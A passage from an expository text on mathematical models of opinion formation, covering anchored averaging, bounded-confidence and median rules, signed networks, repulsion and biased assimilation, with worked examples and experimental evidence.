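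This objection is partly fair, because the model doesn't explain where anchors come from. But it predicts how much of the starting disagreement survives, who moves, and by how much, and those predictions can be wrong. If the anchors are the opinions people held before talking, C must end up below 100 and no group can end up more spread out than it began, so camps that moved apart while talking to each other would be evidence against the model.

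These predictions test the model only if someone records the anchors beforehand. Suppose a researcher sees only the final opinions, 9.2, 27.5 and 75.8. Anchors of 0, 20 and 100 with a susceptibility of 0.5 fit them exactly, but so do anchors of 6.9, 25.6 and 81.9 with a susceptibility of 0.2, and anchors of −27.5, −2.5 and 172.5 with a susceptibility of 0.8. Some set of anchors fits any final opinions at any susceptibility below 1, so anchors inferred from the final opinions can't also explain them. The researcher can only check whether the anchors are believable, and a wish for a tax of −27.5 dollars may not be.

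The private answers in the group experiments avoid this problem, but recording an opinion may itself create some of the attachment that the researcher wants to measure. In Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment, students who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others conformed much less than those who did not. Researchers could test for this effect by asking only a random half of the participants for their opinions beforehand, then checking whether that half's final opinions differ more from one another than the other half's do.

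A researcher can also test for an anchor after the discussion ends. A person with an anchor should then drift back towards it, whereas under plain averaging they should stay where the discussion left them. If C comes down to 76 in a meeting but wants 95 a month later, that is evidence of an anchor, and it doesn't rely on C's account of who was influential. It isn't conclusive, because C may have talked to other people in the meantime, or may have conceded in the meeting without changing their mind.

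Opolot cites psychological evidence that some attitudes are partly heritable, come to mind automatically and survive persuasion that seems to have worked. This supports an anchor that changes much more slowly than stated opinions do. Still, the anchor might be a prior, private evidence that a person can't easily pass on, a defence against mishearing, or a value, like Finn's view that harm abroad counts for half. The equation is the same for all of them, but the forecasts differ once new information arrives. If a study raised the agreed harm of a ton of emissions from 60 to 80 dollars, Finn's anchor for the tax should rise from 30 to 40 and then stay there, while an anchor based on private evidence should weaken as public evidence accumulates. Asking people for their reasons as well as their number before the discussion would help to tell these kinds of anchor apart.

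## Letting people ignore opinions far from their own

An anchor keeps C from coming all the way down, but C still gives B's opinion the same weight whatever it is. If B stopped wanting a tax of 20 dollars and demanded a subsidy of 500, B's opinion would still get half the weight in C's average. In confidence-bound models, each person instead gives no weight to opinions further from their own than a set distance, called their *confidence bound*. These models don't need anchors, and the influence matrix changes from round to round because it depends on people's opinions.

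*A pairwise averaging procedure with application to consensus formation* uses the age of the universe as an example. Someone who thinks it is 13.5 billion years old meets Lisa, who thinks it is 13.0 billion. Each finds the other's estimate reasonable, so the first person moves to 13.4 billion and Lisa to 13.1 billion. The same person then meets Sarah, who thinks it is 6,000 years old. Each thinks the other is a crank, and neither changes their estimate. When a question has no factual answer, people may ignore distant opinions for other reasons. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues suggest that people may not understand a distant view, may have conflicting interests, or may feel social pressure not to discuss it.

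### Everyone at once, or two at a time

In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, everyone updates their opinion at the same time. Each person's new opinion is the plain average of all opinions within the bound, including their own.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Bound 0.25, round 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
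| Bound 0.25, round 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bound 0.45, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Bound 0.45, round 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Bound 0.45, round 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Bound 0.45, round 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With a bound of 0.25, the person at 0 hears only the person at 0.1, and nobody on the left hears anyone on the right. Two groups form, at 0.13 and 0.80, and opinions stop changing after two rounds. With a bound of 0.45, the people at 0.3 and 0.7 hear each other from the start and then draw in the others.

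The switch between these outcomes is abrupt. With a bound of 0.39, opinions still settle into separate groups at 0.13 and 0.80. With a bound of 0.40, just wide enough to cover the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, everyone settles at an opinion of 0.39. A change of 0.01 in the bound therefore determines whether the group agrees, whereas under plain averaging or with anchors, a small change in a weight changes the result only slightly. No survey measures a bound to within 0.01.

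In the rule that Deffuant and co-authors proposed in 2000, two randomly chosen people meet at a time. As Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) write it in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, if opinions x and x′ differ by less than the bound d, then x moves to x + μ(x′ − x) and x′ moves to x′ + μ(x − x′). Otherwise neither opinion changes. The number μ lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 both opinions move to the midpoint. The researchers were thinking of farmers who would collect many opinions before deciding whether to adopt greener practices under the European Union's agricultural policy.

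The outcome now depends on who happens to meet first. With the same five people, a bound of 0.24 and μ = 0.5, suppose the people at 0.1 and 0.3 meet first. Both move to 0.2, which is within reach of the person at 0, and the three eventually settle together at 0.13. If the people at 0 and 0.1 meet first instead, both move to 0.05. The person at 0.3 is then 0.25 from the nearest other person, which is outside the bound, and never changes opinion again. Even a forecaster who knew every opinion and the exact bound could predict only the probability of each outcome.

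If everyone has the same bound, the population's average opinion never changes under the pair rule, because the two moves in each meeting cancel out. The average can change when everyone averages at once, as it does for the five people, who start with an average of 0.40 and agree on 0.38.

### How a connected group comes apart

A group can split even when every neighbouring pair of opinions starts within the bound. Hegselmann and Krause show that two, three or four people reach consensus exactly when no initial gap between neighbouring opinions is wider than the bound, but that with five people this condition no longer guarantees consensus.

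In a simple example, six people hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each hears only those within 0.2. At first, a chain of listeners connects everyone. The person at 0 hears only someone higher and moves up, while the person at 1 moves down. The middle two have a neighbour on either side and move little, though after four rounds they are slightly closer together, 0.16 apart. In the fifth round, the person who started at 0 comes within reach of the lower of the two and pulls that person down, while the person who started at 1 pulls the upper one up. This leaves the middle two 0.24 apart, too far to hear each other, and the group ends with three people at 0.33 and three at 0.67.

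Hegselmann and Krause find the same process in larger simulated populations. Opinions cluster near the ends of the range, and the clusters draw in people from thinly populated stretches until a gap wider than the bound opens somewhere between them. If everyone has the same bound and updates at the same time, such a gap can never close, because nobody on either side listens to anyone on the other.

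This answers Abelson's question with a fairly weak assumption. The population divides even though people have no grudges or anchors and each moves to the average of the opinions they hear. Everyone within a group ends up agreeing exactly, and nobody is left between groups. As with anchors, the groups can't end up further apart than the most extreme opinions were at the start. Starnini and colleagues therefore treat this as a model of fragmentation and look to other mechanisms, chiefly people moving away from views they reject, to explain polarization.

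### How many groups to expect

If opinions start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair rule produces roughly 1/(2d) large groups, rounded down. Deffuant and colleagues reason that each group draws in everyone within d on either side, so groups sit about 2d apart and the outermost ones about d from the ends of the scale. A bound of d = 0.1 gives about five groups, 0.2 gives two, and anything above 0.3 gives one.

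Hegselmann and Krause's rule leaves fewer groups than the pair rule at the same bound. In single runs with 625 randomly placed opinions, a bound of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus, where the pair rule would typically leave two large groups. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, a survey of both rules, reports that one central group splits into two when the bound falls below about 0.27 for pairs and about 0.19 when everyone averages at once. The way people meet therefore matters about as much as how tolerant they are, so anyone using the rule has to decide whether the setting is more like a meeting or a series of private chats.

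These thresholds are less solid than two decimal places suggest.

- The pair rule also leaves a few stragglers near the ends of the scale, and sometimes between the large groups, at bounds well above 0.27. Counting them or not changes the answer.
- For averaging everyone, another calculation put the threshold near 0.22. Lorenz suspects that one reason is that it divided the scale into 1,000 steps and his own used 1,001.
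- Just below the range of bounds that gives two camps, consensus comes back, because a tiny central group very slowly draws the camps together. The slowest cases in Lorenz's calculations took over 20,000 rounds, which for any practical forecast is the same as never.
- In a large society where each person is linked to only a fixed number of others, the threshold seems to rise from about 0.2 to 0.5.

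Nearly all the simulations that Lorenz surveys also start from evenly spread opinions. If everyone starts between 0.4 and 0.6, a bound of 0.2 produces agreement at once. If half start at 0.1 and half at 0.9, nobody's opinion changes even with a bound of 0.7. A modeller with survey data should start the simulation from the actual opinions instead of using 1/(2d).

The number of issues matters too. Lorenz reports that consensus needs a wider bound if people compare their positions on several independent issues together, but a narrower one if the issues share a fixed budget, so that more for one means less for another.

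### When people differ in tolerance

A few tolerant people can change the result. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 200 people under the pair rule, 192 with a bound of 0.2 and 8 with a bound of 0.4. At first two camps formed near 0.35 and 0.75, as they would have without the eight. The tolerant people stayed around 0.5, talked to both camps and gradually drew them together. After 12,000 meetings, or about 60 per person, the camps had come close enough to influence each other and had merged. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of less tolerant people per tolerant one.

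Lorenz describes a stronger result, in which people with bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 can reach consensus when mixed, although both bounds are below the pair rule's threshold and neither group could agree alone. However, the average opinion is no longer fixed. Open-minded people drift towards the closed-minded, who hardly move, so the final agreement can be far from the population's initial average. If a few closed-minded people start at the two extremes, everyone between them may gather in the centre, divide between the ends, or all drift to one end, depending on how open-minded they are.

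Hegselmann and Krause also let people consider opinions further from their own in one direction than in the other. When everyone's bound is wider on the right, groups and any consensus form further to the right. A lopsided bound might describe people who are keen to hear calls for a higher tax but quickly dismiss calls for a lower one.

### A general theory of selective listening

A sharp bound is one way to discount distant views, and it would help to know which conclusions still hold when the details change. In *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2021) study every updating rule that has three properties.

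- *Normalization*: if everybody agrees, nobody moves.
- *Monotonicity*: if some opinions rise and none falls, nobody's updated opinion falls.
- *Translation invariance*: if everybody's opinion rises by 5, all the updated opinions rise by 5.

Weighted averages, medians, and averages that leave out the highest and lowest opinions all pass the three tests. The Friedkin and Johnsen rule fails the first, since people with different anchors don't stay in agreement. The village experiments on guessing the colour of a bag fit normalization and monotonicity reasonably well. Groups that agreed kept their guess even when it was wrong, and when their neighbours' guesses changed, nearly all players moved the same way.

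A sharp confidence bound violates monotonicity. Suppose someone at 0.3 with a bound of 0.25 hears one other person, who is at 0.5, and moves to 0.4. If the other person had been at 0.6, the listener would have stayed at 0.3, so raising one person's opinion can lower another's. The theory therefore doesn't cover the models of the last few pages, but it does cover a similar model in which people limit the pull of distant opinions instead of ignoring them.

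The cap comes from a method that the statistician Peter Huber devised for estimating a quantity from data with a few wild errors. The discomfort of differing from someone grows with the square of the distance up to a limit, and beyond that only in proportion to the distance. Suppose B is at 20, hears A at 0 and C at 100, and gives each of them a weight of 0.25. With plain averaging B moves to 35, and with a limit of 30 B moves to 23.3. If C asked for 1,000 dollars instead, averaging would take B to 260, but with the cap B would still move to 23.3. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a rule has their three properties exactly when people could arrive at it by minimising a discomfort of this general kind, which depends only on distances and makes people prefer to move in the same direction as those around them.

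Because a person may respond to someone at some times and not at others, each rule gives two networks. Ada has a strong link to Ben if she reacts to a change in his opinion whatever everyone else thinks, and a weak link if she would react in at least one situation. The two networks are the same under averaging, since a positive weight always counts, but they can be very different under a median.

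The conditions for convergence from the section on repeated averaging then split into sufficient conditions on the strong links and necessary conditions on the weak links. If everyone has at least one strong link and the strong network is aperiodic, opinions settle from any starting point. Settling from every starting point is guaranteed only if the weak network is aperiodic. Consensus is guaranteed if the strong links form a single closed, aperiodic group, and only if the weak links do too. When the weak links meet this condition but the strong links don't, whether people agree depends on their initial opinions as well as the network. Even when opinions never settle, each person's average opinion over time does, so someone who alternates forever between 0 and 60 has a long-run average of 30.

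### Medians in a connected network

Suppose three people hold the opinion 10 and three others hold 90. Each person averages the opinions of their own group, including themselves, and one person from the other group. The network is connected, and after one round those at 10 move to (10 + 10 + 10 + 90)/4 = 30 and those at 90 move to 70. The gap halves every round, so all six approach 50.

If people take the median instead, a person in the low group hears 10, 10, 10 and 90. The middle two numbers are both 10, so the person stays at 10. People at 90 stay there for the same reason, so the groups never move, even though each person hears someone from the other side in every round. The groups have weak links, since the outside opinion would matter if the insiders disagreed among themselves, but no strong ones.

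A campaign would also work differently if people take medians. If one member of the low group switches to 90, all three members hear two 10s and two 90s. They move to 50, the midpoint of the middle two, and stay there, while the other group stays at 90. If two members switch, the third hears 90 three times and follows, so everyone ends at 90. Under averaging, each extra convert would shift the eventual consensus by the same 13 dollars. So a campaigner who believes people average can spread the effort across groups, while one who believes they take medians should concentrate on one group until the rest of its members follow.

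Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect this to research on behaviours that people adopt only after seeing several others do so. They also show that under such rules, disturbing a consensus can cause lasting division, even in a connected network.

### A crowd that agrees on the wrong answer

If the numbers are estimates, ignoring outliers makes it harder to guarantee that a large crowd will reach the truth. Under averaging, the consensus of a large crowd with no shared error approaches the truth as long as nobody keeps a noticeable share of the influence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that for their wider family of rules, vanishing influence removes only the randomness from the consensus, and only if it vanishes fast enough. The consensus is sure to settle on the truth only if the errors and the updating rule are also symmetrical. Otherwise a large crowd can settle very precisely on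 a wrong value.

For example, suppose the true harm from a ton of emissions is 50 dollars, and 80% of people estimate 40 while the other 20% estimate 90. The errors cancel, so people who average the estimates reach 50. If everyone takes the median of all the estimates instead, they agree on 40, however large the crowd is. But the median does better if 80% of people correctly estimate 50 and 20% say 90 because they all read the same bad article, since the average is then 58 and the median is 50. Which rule is more accurate depends on whether the minority knows something the majority doesn't.

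In the published version, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a trade-off between how connected a society is and how far its rule departs from averaging. Medians help show why. Someone who takes the median of three opinions copies one person's opinion, including its error. If people typically miss by 10 dollars, the median of three opinions misses by about 6.7 and the average by 5.8. With 101 opinions, the figures are about 1.25 and 1. Individual errors can still cancel out in a society that listens selectively, but its members need more contacts.

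### What a sensible listener would do

We can work out what a threshold would look like in someone who only wants to be right. Suppose Ada estimates that some quantity between 0 and 100 is about 50. She thinks that four in five people are as well informed as she is, so their estimates typically differ from hers by 10, and that the rest pick a number at random. She would move halfway to another person's estimate if she were sure they were informed, and keep her own if she were sure they were guessing.

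| Distance from Ada's estimate | Probability that the other person is informed | How far Ada moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 68% | 6.8 |
| 30 | 15% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

Although Ada is applying Bayes' rule, she has something like a confidence bound. The bound is gradual, and its width depends on the question as much as on her. If informed people typically differed by 30, an estimate 40 away from hers wouldn't look suspicious. As the distance to the other estimate increases, her move grows, peaks and then gradually shrinks. Under plain averaging it would keep growing, and under a sharp bound it would grow and then drop to zero.

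### What experiments have found

Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, found no effect of distance between opinions. They asked 85 science and engineering students at two Argentine universities 20 factual questions with numerical answers that people can estimate from common knowledge, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 5. The students then answered again after seeing another answer. For half the questions, the experimenters said it came from an earlier participant and gave that person's confidence. For the other half, they said it was a group's average. In fact, a computer had generated all these answers at random within 20% of the truth.

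After dropping 56 outliers, Chacoma and Zanette had 1,644 pairs of answers. Students shown one person's answer kept their own 61% of the time, adopted the other 14% of the time and compromised 25% of the time. With a group average, they kept their own 53% of the time and compromised 38% of the time. Their choice depended little on how far apart the two answers were, but strongly on confidence. Students with the highest confidence never changed their answers when shown one from someone with no confidence. Chacoma and Zanette say this conflicts with confidence-bound models.

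Chacoma and Zanette's experiment is good evidence against a fixed bound on factual questions, and weaker evidence about other kinds. Every answer the students saw was close to the truth, so a student whose own estimate was far from that answer was usually badly wrong and may have suspected it. No student saw an absurd answer like Sarah's 6,000 years. The experiment also discarded outliers, which removed some of the largest distances, and people have little at stake in a factual estimate. An earlier experiment with the same design had found that students' responses fell into separate regions according to both distance and confidence, but Chacoma and Zanette could not reproduce this.

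If there is always some chance that a person compromises, however distant the other opinion, no gap between opinions has to be permanent. In Chacoma and Zanette's model, which uses numbers from their experiment, the whole population moves towards a consensus, and the spread of opinion halves about every 16 encounters per person. Lorenz notes that simulations with softened bounds give clusters much like those with sharp ones. Both results can hold if the clusters form quickly and take a very long time to merge.

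Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*, tested people on a question of values and found a pattern closer to Ada's. They collected 158 short essays on whether the government should redistribute wealth, and in February 2020 they had 1,068 other Americans each read one. They used nine questions to place every reader and writer on a scale from −27 (strongly against) to +27 (strongly in favour). Each reader was randomly assigned to a writer who broadly agreed or disagreed with them, and who had a lot or little in common with them in other ways, such as hobbies or home town.

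The gap between reader and writer closed most when they had started 15 to 20 points apart. It closed less at larger distances, which plain averaging can't explain. But it did not widen even at the largest distances, and readers with strong views still moved a little towards a writer on the other side. Only readers who had started within 5 points of their writer moved away on average. Nearly all of them were on the same side as the writer, and some became more extreme after reading.

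This supports the idea that influence weakens with distance, and counts against the idea that it stops at some point. Balietti and colleagues caution that the distance groups contained different mixtures of people. Two people on the same side can't be more than 27 points apart, so all the largest distances involve opponents, and usually someone with strong views. Distance, opposition and strength of feeling rise together, and this design can't fully separate their effects. The effects were also small. Support for redistribution rose by an average of 0.47 points on a scale 54 points long. Readers gave their second answers straight after reading.

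Other studies provide less direct evidence about the threshold. In *Modeling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behavior*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) used a consensus model, in which people differ in how easily others influence them, to predict how the judgments of 861 people online changed. This suggests that a model without a threshold can predict some opinion change, at least when people are judging facts.

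*Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (Vargas-Pérez, Giráldez-Cru and Cordón, 2025) fitted the pair rule to the share of people in Spanish monthly surveys who named immigration among the country's main problems, from January 2023 to April 2024. Even with a bound that could change every month, the rule followed the swings less well than a version in which people also move away from distant views. This isn't strong evidence against a threshold, because the pair rule keeps the average opinion fixed, while public concern about immigration presumably rises and falls with the news, which the model leaves out.

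In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) estimate bounds from the opinions of each user's online neighbours. They measure how far the range of those opinions extends below and above the user's own. This gives each person a separate bound on either side, which suits Hegselmann and Krause's lopsided case. But the people someone is connected to aren't necessarily the ones whose opinions would change their mind. People also have similar neighbours because of where they live and work. And if a user at 0.4 has neighbours only between 0.5 and 0.8, the lower bound is −0.1, which makes no sense as a tolerance.

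### A trait, a state of mind or a stand-in for identity

The experiments can look contradictory if the bound is a fixed trait, a person's general open-mindedness. Weisbuch and colleagues offer this reading and another, in which the bound is the person's current uncertainty. Someone who has no idea what the right tax is will consider anything from 0 to 100, while someone who has thought about it for years will consider a narrower range.

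If the bound reflects uncertainty, it should shrink as people hear more opinions and feel better informed. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated this with a bound that started at 0.5, which would have produced consensus if it had stayed fixed. Instead, most of the simulated people gathered in two groups, at about 0.42 and 0.60, because the bound shrank before they finished converging. Chacoma and Zanette's data also suggest that people grow more confident as they hear other opinions. After seeing another answer, students became more confident in 26% of cases and less confident in 3%, almost regardless of how far that answer was from their own.

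The third possibility is that people listen to those they see as similar to themselves, and treat distance on the issue only as a clue to who is similar. The essay experiment offers some support for this. Readers who had more in common with the writer expected to feel closer to them. Each extra point of felt closeness, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with 16.3% higher odds that the gap between their opinions would shrink, so a reader who felt very close was nearly twice as likely to converge as one who felt no closeness. Balietti and colleagues did not assign closeness itself at random, so part of this association may arise because readers who were persuaded came to like the writer.

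But the distance between two people's opinions also affects how close they feel. Readers felt much less close to the writer after learning that they disagreed, and only slightly closer after learning that they agreed. This fits Oktar and colleagues' finding that people with more extreme opinions are quicker to see someone who disagrees as biased or cold. So people may stop listening to someone with a distant opinion because they see that person as an outsider. A confidence bound would then fit the data well enough but describe the wrong cause. Seeing the speaker as an outsider would also explain why distance had no effect when people saw anonymous numbers about factual matters and learned nothing about who gave them.

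The explanations usually predict the same thing, since allies tend to hold similar views and opponents distant ones. They differ when an ally's view is distant or an opponent's is close. With a fixed bound, Eva ignores a fellow party member who wants a tax of 200 dollars and listens to an opponent who wants 50. If she goes by identity instead, she does the reverse. A researcher could test this by showing people the same number with different labels, and varying the distance independently of the label. The essay experiment came close to this, but its labels were hobbies and home towns, and the writers' politics showed in their essays.

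Which explanation is right matters most for attempts to bring camps together. If people ignore opinions beyond a set distance from their own, someone in the middle can be heard by both sides, and eight tolerant people in 200 are enough to produce agreement. If people listen by identity, the person in the middle may belong to neither side and persuade no one, and a message has a better chance if it comes from a member of the camp it is meant to persuade. If people are merely unsure, it is best to start the conversation early, before either side has made up its mind.

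## Modelling people who move further apart

The models so far can preserve disagreement but can't widen it. Averaging, anchors and confidence bounds all mix numbers that are already in the group, so if everyone starts out wanting a tax between 0 and 100 dollars, no one can end up wanting 110. Yet Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, cite studies in which opinions moved towards opposite poles among college students, in culturally mixed work teams, and among Americans on abortion and the war in Iraq.

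Averaging can move moderates further apart within the starting range of opinions. Suppose four people want taxes of 0, 50, 50 and 100 dollars, and the people at 0 and 100 never change their minds. One moderate moves halfway towards the person at 0, to 25, and the other moves halfway towards the person at 100, to 75. The range is still 100, but the standard deviation has risen from about 35 to about 40.

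Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, measure disagreement only between people who influence each other. They square the difference in opinion between each linked pair, multiply it by the strength of the link, and add up the results. With links of strength 1, the total in the example falls from 5,000 to 1,250. They proved that if influence is mutual, a round of averaging never raises this total, however strongly people prefer the company of similar people. Under plain averaging, that preference only slows agreement, though many commentators blame it for polarization.

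A model needs another mechanism to move people's opinions past their starting points. People may move away from others' opinions, read mixed information as support for their own side, or give each other new reasons for a view they already share.

### Friends and enemies

In 2013 the control theorist Claudio Altafini let some influence weights be negative, which turns the network into a *signed network*. A positive weight marks a friend and a negative weight an enemy. As Grabisch and Rusinowska write the rule, person i's opinion changes at the rate

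dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| (sgn(aᵢⱼ) xⱼ − xᵢ),

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j and sgn is its sign, +1 or −1. Opinions lie on either side of a neutral point, 0. A friend at 6 pulls a person towards 6, and an enemy at 6 pulls them towards −6.

Suppose A and B are friends, C is an enemy of both, and their opinions are 6, 2 and 1. In a version that runs in rounds, each person averages the three opinions with equal weight, reversing the sign of an enemy's opinion. A and B both move to (6 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2.33, and C moves to (1 − 6 − 2)/3 = −2.33. Further rounds change nothing. C started mildly on the same side as the others and ended up opposed to them, outside the starting range of 1 to 6.

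Two groups settle at opposite values if the network has *structural balance*, meaning that all links within each group are friendly and all links between the groups are hostile. Reversing the sign of every opinion in one group turns the rule into plain averaging, because a pull towards the mirror image of an enemy's opinion becomes, with the new signs, an ordinary pull towards the enemy's opinion. Everyone then reaches a consensus under the usual conditions, and undoing the reversal puts the groups at equal distances on either side of 0.

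Proskurnikov and Tempo cover the model in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) and note that the result holds for almost all starting opinions. The exceptions are cases where the reversed opinions average to 0. For example, two equally influential enemies who both start at 5 both end up neutral.

If a network lacks structural balance and each person can influence every other, directly or indirectly, everyone's opinion ends at 0. This happens when three people are all enemies. It also happens when A and B are friends with a common enemy, C, and B then makes friends with C while A and C stay enemies. That one new friendship turns a lasting division into general indifference, so a forecast requires knowing whether each tie is friendly or hostile, which few surveys record.

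The model also widens divisions less than one might expect. Nobody ends up further from neutral than the most extreme starting opinion. If two camps are equally large and everyone is equally influential, the gap between the camps' averages doesn't grow. Camps that average 6 and 1 settle at 2.5 and −2.5, still five apart but now on opposite sides of neutral. Where they settle depends on where the modeller puts the neutral point. The mirror image of a 60-dollar tax is 40 dollars if neutral is 50, and 0 dollars if neutral is 30.

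*Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination* (Eger, 2013) models people who want to match their own group and the "opposite" of what other groups think, but each person can have a different idea of what the opposite is. For some, the opposite of anything an outsider says is the most extreme view on the scale. Eger simulates six people in four groups who all start at 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and they separate into extreme and moderate positions. Agreement can last only at an opinion that everybody regards as its own opposite.

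### Repulsion that depends on distance

In other models there are no fixed enemies, and a person is repelled by anyone whose opinion is too far away. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, write this on a scale from 0 to 1 as

new opinion = own + α × (1 − γ × distance) × (other's − own),

and cut off any result that falls outside the scale. The number α is how persuasive a message is, and γ is how quickly its influence fades with distance. If γ is 0, this is plain averaging. If γ is between 0 and 1, distant opinions have less pull than averaging would give them. If γ is above 1, influence turns negative at distances beyond 1/γ.

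Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 2, so that repulsion starts at a distance of 0.5. Someone at 0.3 moves up to 0.36 after hearing an opinion of 0.6, but down to 0.24 after hearing 0.9. If the person at 0.9 reacts in the same way, one exchange moves the pair outside their starting range, to 0.24 and 0.96, and three exchanges move them to the two ends of the scale.

### Do people move away?

Older experiments on repulsion are hard to interpret. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) point out in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* that some of them showed participants both a distant out-group and an in-group more extreme than the participant, so a move away from the out-group could have been a move towards the in-group. Others did not account for general drift in opinion. In a 1972 study, expectant mothers heard an argument for breastfeeding, and those whose skin colour differed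 from the speaker's liked the idea less a week later. Mäs and Flache explain that all the mothers may have been losing enthusiasm that week, with only the similar speakers counteracting the trend.

Takács and colleagues avoided both problems by showing each participant one other person's opinion at a time and measuring the participant's own opinion just before and just after. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen rated, from 0 to 100, their opinions on issues without a true answer. They then saw other people's ratings, 617 times in all. The further away the other opinion was, the more they moved towards it. The fitted equation implies that a student 50 points away moved about 10 points closer, and one 80 points away about 17. Students moved away mostly when the other opinion was already very close to their own. Those who agreed perfectly with the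 other person shifted by about 4 points on average, perhaps because they wanted to be a little different.

In the second experiment, researchers tried to make participants dislike their partners. One hundred students from all faculties interacted in pairs, and in some rounds a participant learned that their partner had exploited them in a cooperation game or sent them a stigmatising message. This made no clear difference to their opinions.

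| After seeing the partner's opinion | No attempt to create dislike | Attempt to create dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards it | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not move | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The attempt was weak, though, lowering the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still on the friendly side of neutral. Participants were anonymous and probably assumed that their partners were students like themselves. Eger objects that an experiment without group identities can't test a theory about groups, and Takács and colleagues concede that identity may be what triggers repulsion outside the laboratory. So the results are strong evidence against the rule that distance alone repels, but much weaker evidence against the signed network, where hostility depends on who the other person is.

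To look for repulsion where it should be easiest to find, Keijzer and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 Dutch people with an interest in politics, many of whom held strong views. Each participant read short posts for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. Keijzer and colleagues estimated that influence turns negative when opinions differ by about 80% of the length of the scale, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that such a point exists, and they call the evidence for repulsion weak. In a second study, 272 people read posts that earlier participants had written, and their opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing.

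Even if the 80% figure is right, repulsion would have little effect in a moderate population. When opinions are spread evenly over the scale, only 4% of random pairs are that far apart, compared with half of random pairs when the population is split equally between the two ends. Repulsion could therefore help to maintain an extreme division, but it would be unlikely to start one. In a simulation that used the fitted values, attraction between closer opinions easily outweighed repulsion.

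The wording of the posts mattered more than distance. Keijzer and colleagues phrased some posts in terms of harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others in terms of loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. Readers moved towards posts in their own side's moral language. In the fitted model, strongly right-wing readers move away from posts phrased in terms of harm and fairness, even if they already agreed with the conclusion. A week later the effect of wording had gone, but the overall shift in opinion had, if anything, grown.

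### Reading mixed evidence as support

*Biased assimilation* is the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view at face value and to look for flaws in evidence against it. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same inconclusive evidence to people on both sides of an issue and found that both sides' views became more extreme. This can happen without anyone disliking the other side.

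Dandekar and colleagues turned this into an updating rule. An opinion x between 0 and 1 is a person's degree of support for one side, and s is the average support among the people or sources they listen to. If those sources together have a weight of 1 and the person's own opinion has a weight of w, then

new x = (w x + xᵇ s) / (w + xᵇ s + (1 − x)ᵇ (1 − s)).

The bias b measures how strongly people's present view affects how they interpret what they hear. When b is 0, the rule is plain averaging. When w = 0, the rule is easiest to follow in odds, because the new odds are the old odds raised to the power b, multiplied by s/(1 − s). Suppose one person is at 0.7, another is at 0.3, and both hear a balanced mixture, s = 0.5.

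| Bias b | Person at 0.7 moves to | Person at 0.3 moves to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

When b is above 1, the model has a tipping point, and anyone who starts on one side of it drifts to that end of the scale. When b is 2, the tipping point is 1 − s. If 60% of what people hear favours a policy (s = 0.6), those who start above 0.4 become complete supporters and those who start below 0.4 become complete opponents, although they all hear the same thing. When b is below 1, everyone settles at a single value, which can still be more extreme than the sources. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.6, that value is 0.69.

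The main theorem is about a network of two equally large groups. One group starts at some x above one half and the other at 1 − x. Everyone has the same bias, and people give no separate weight to their own current opinion. Let h again be the share of attention that people give to their own group, with h above one half. Dandekar and colleagues state the thresholds using the ratio of links inside and outside the group. In terms of h, the thresholds are as follows.

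- If b is below 2(1 − h), the groups reach consensus at one half.
- If b is at least 2(1 − h) but below 1, they settle at two different values and stay there.
- If b is 1 or more, one group goes to 1 and the other to 0.

The lower threshold is the bias b above which a small disagreement grows. When opinions are near one half, each round multiplies the gap between the groups by b + 2h − 1. With plain averaging (b = 0), this factor is always below 1, so the gap shrinks. The factor exceeds 1 when b is above 2(1 − h). For groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 and give 80% of their attention to their own side (h = 0.8), the threshold is 0.4.

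| Bias b | Higher group after one round | Higher group in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

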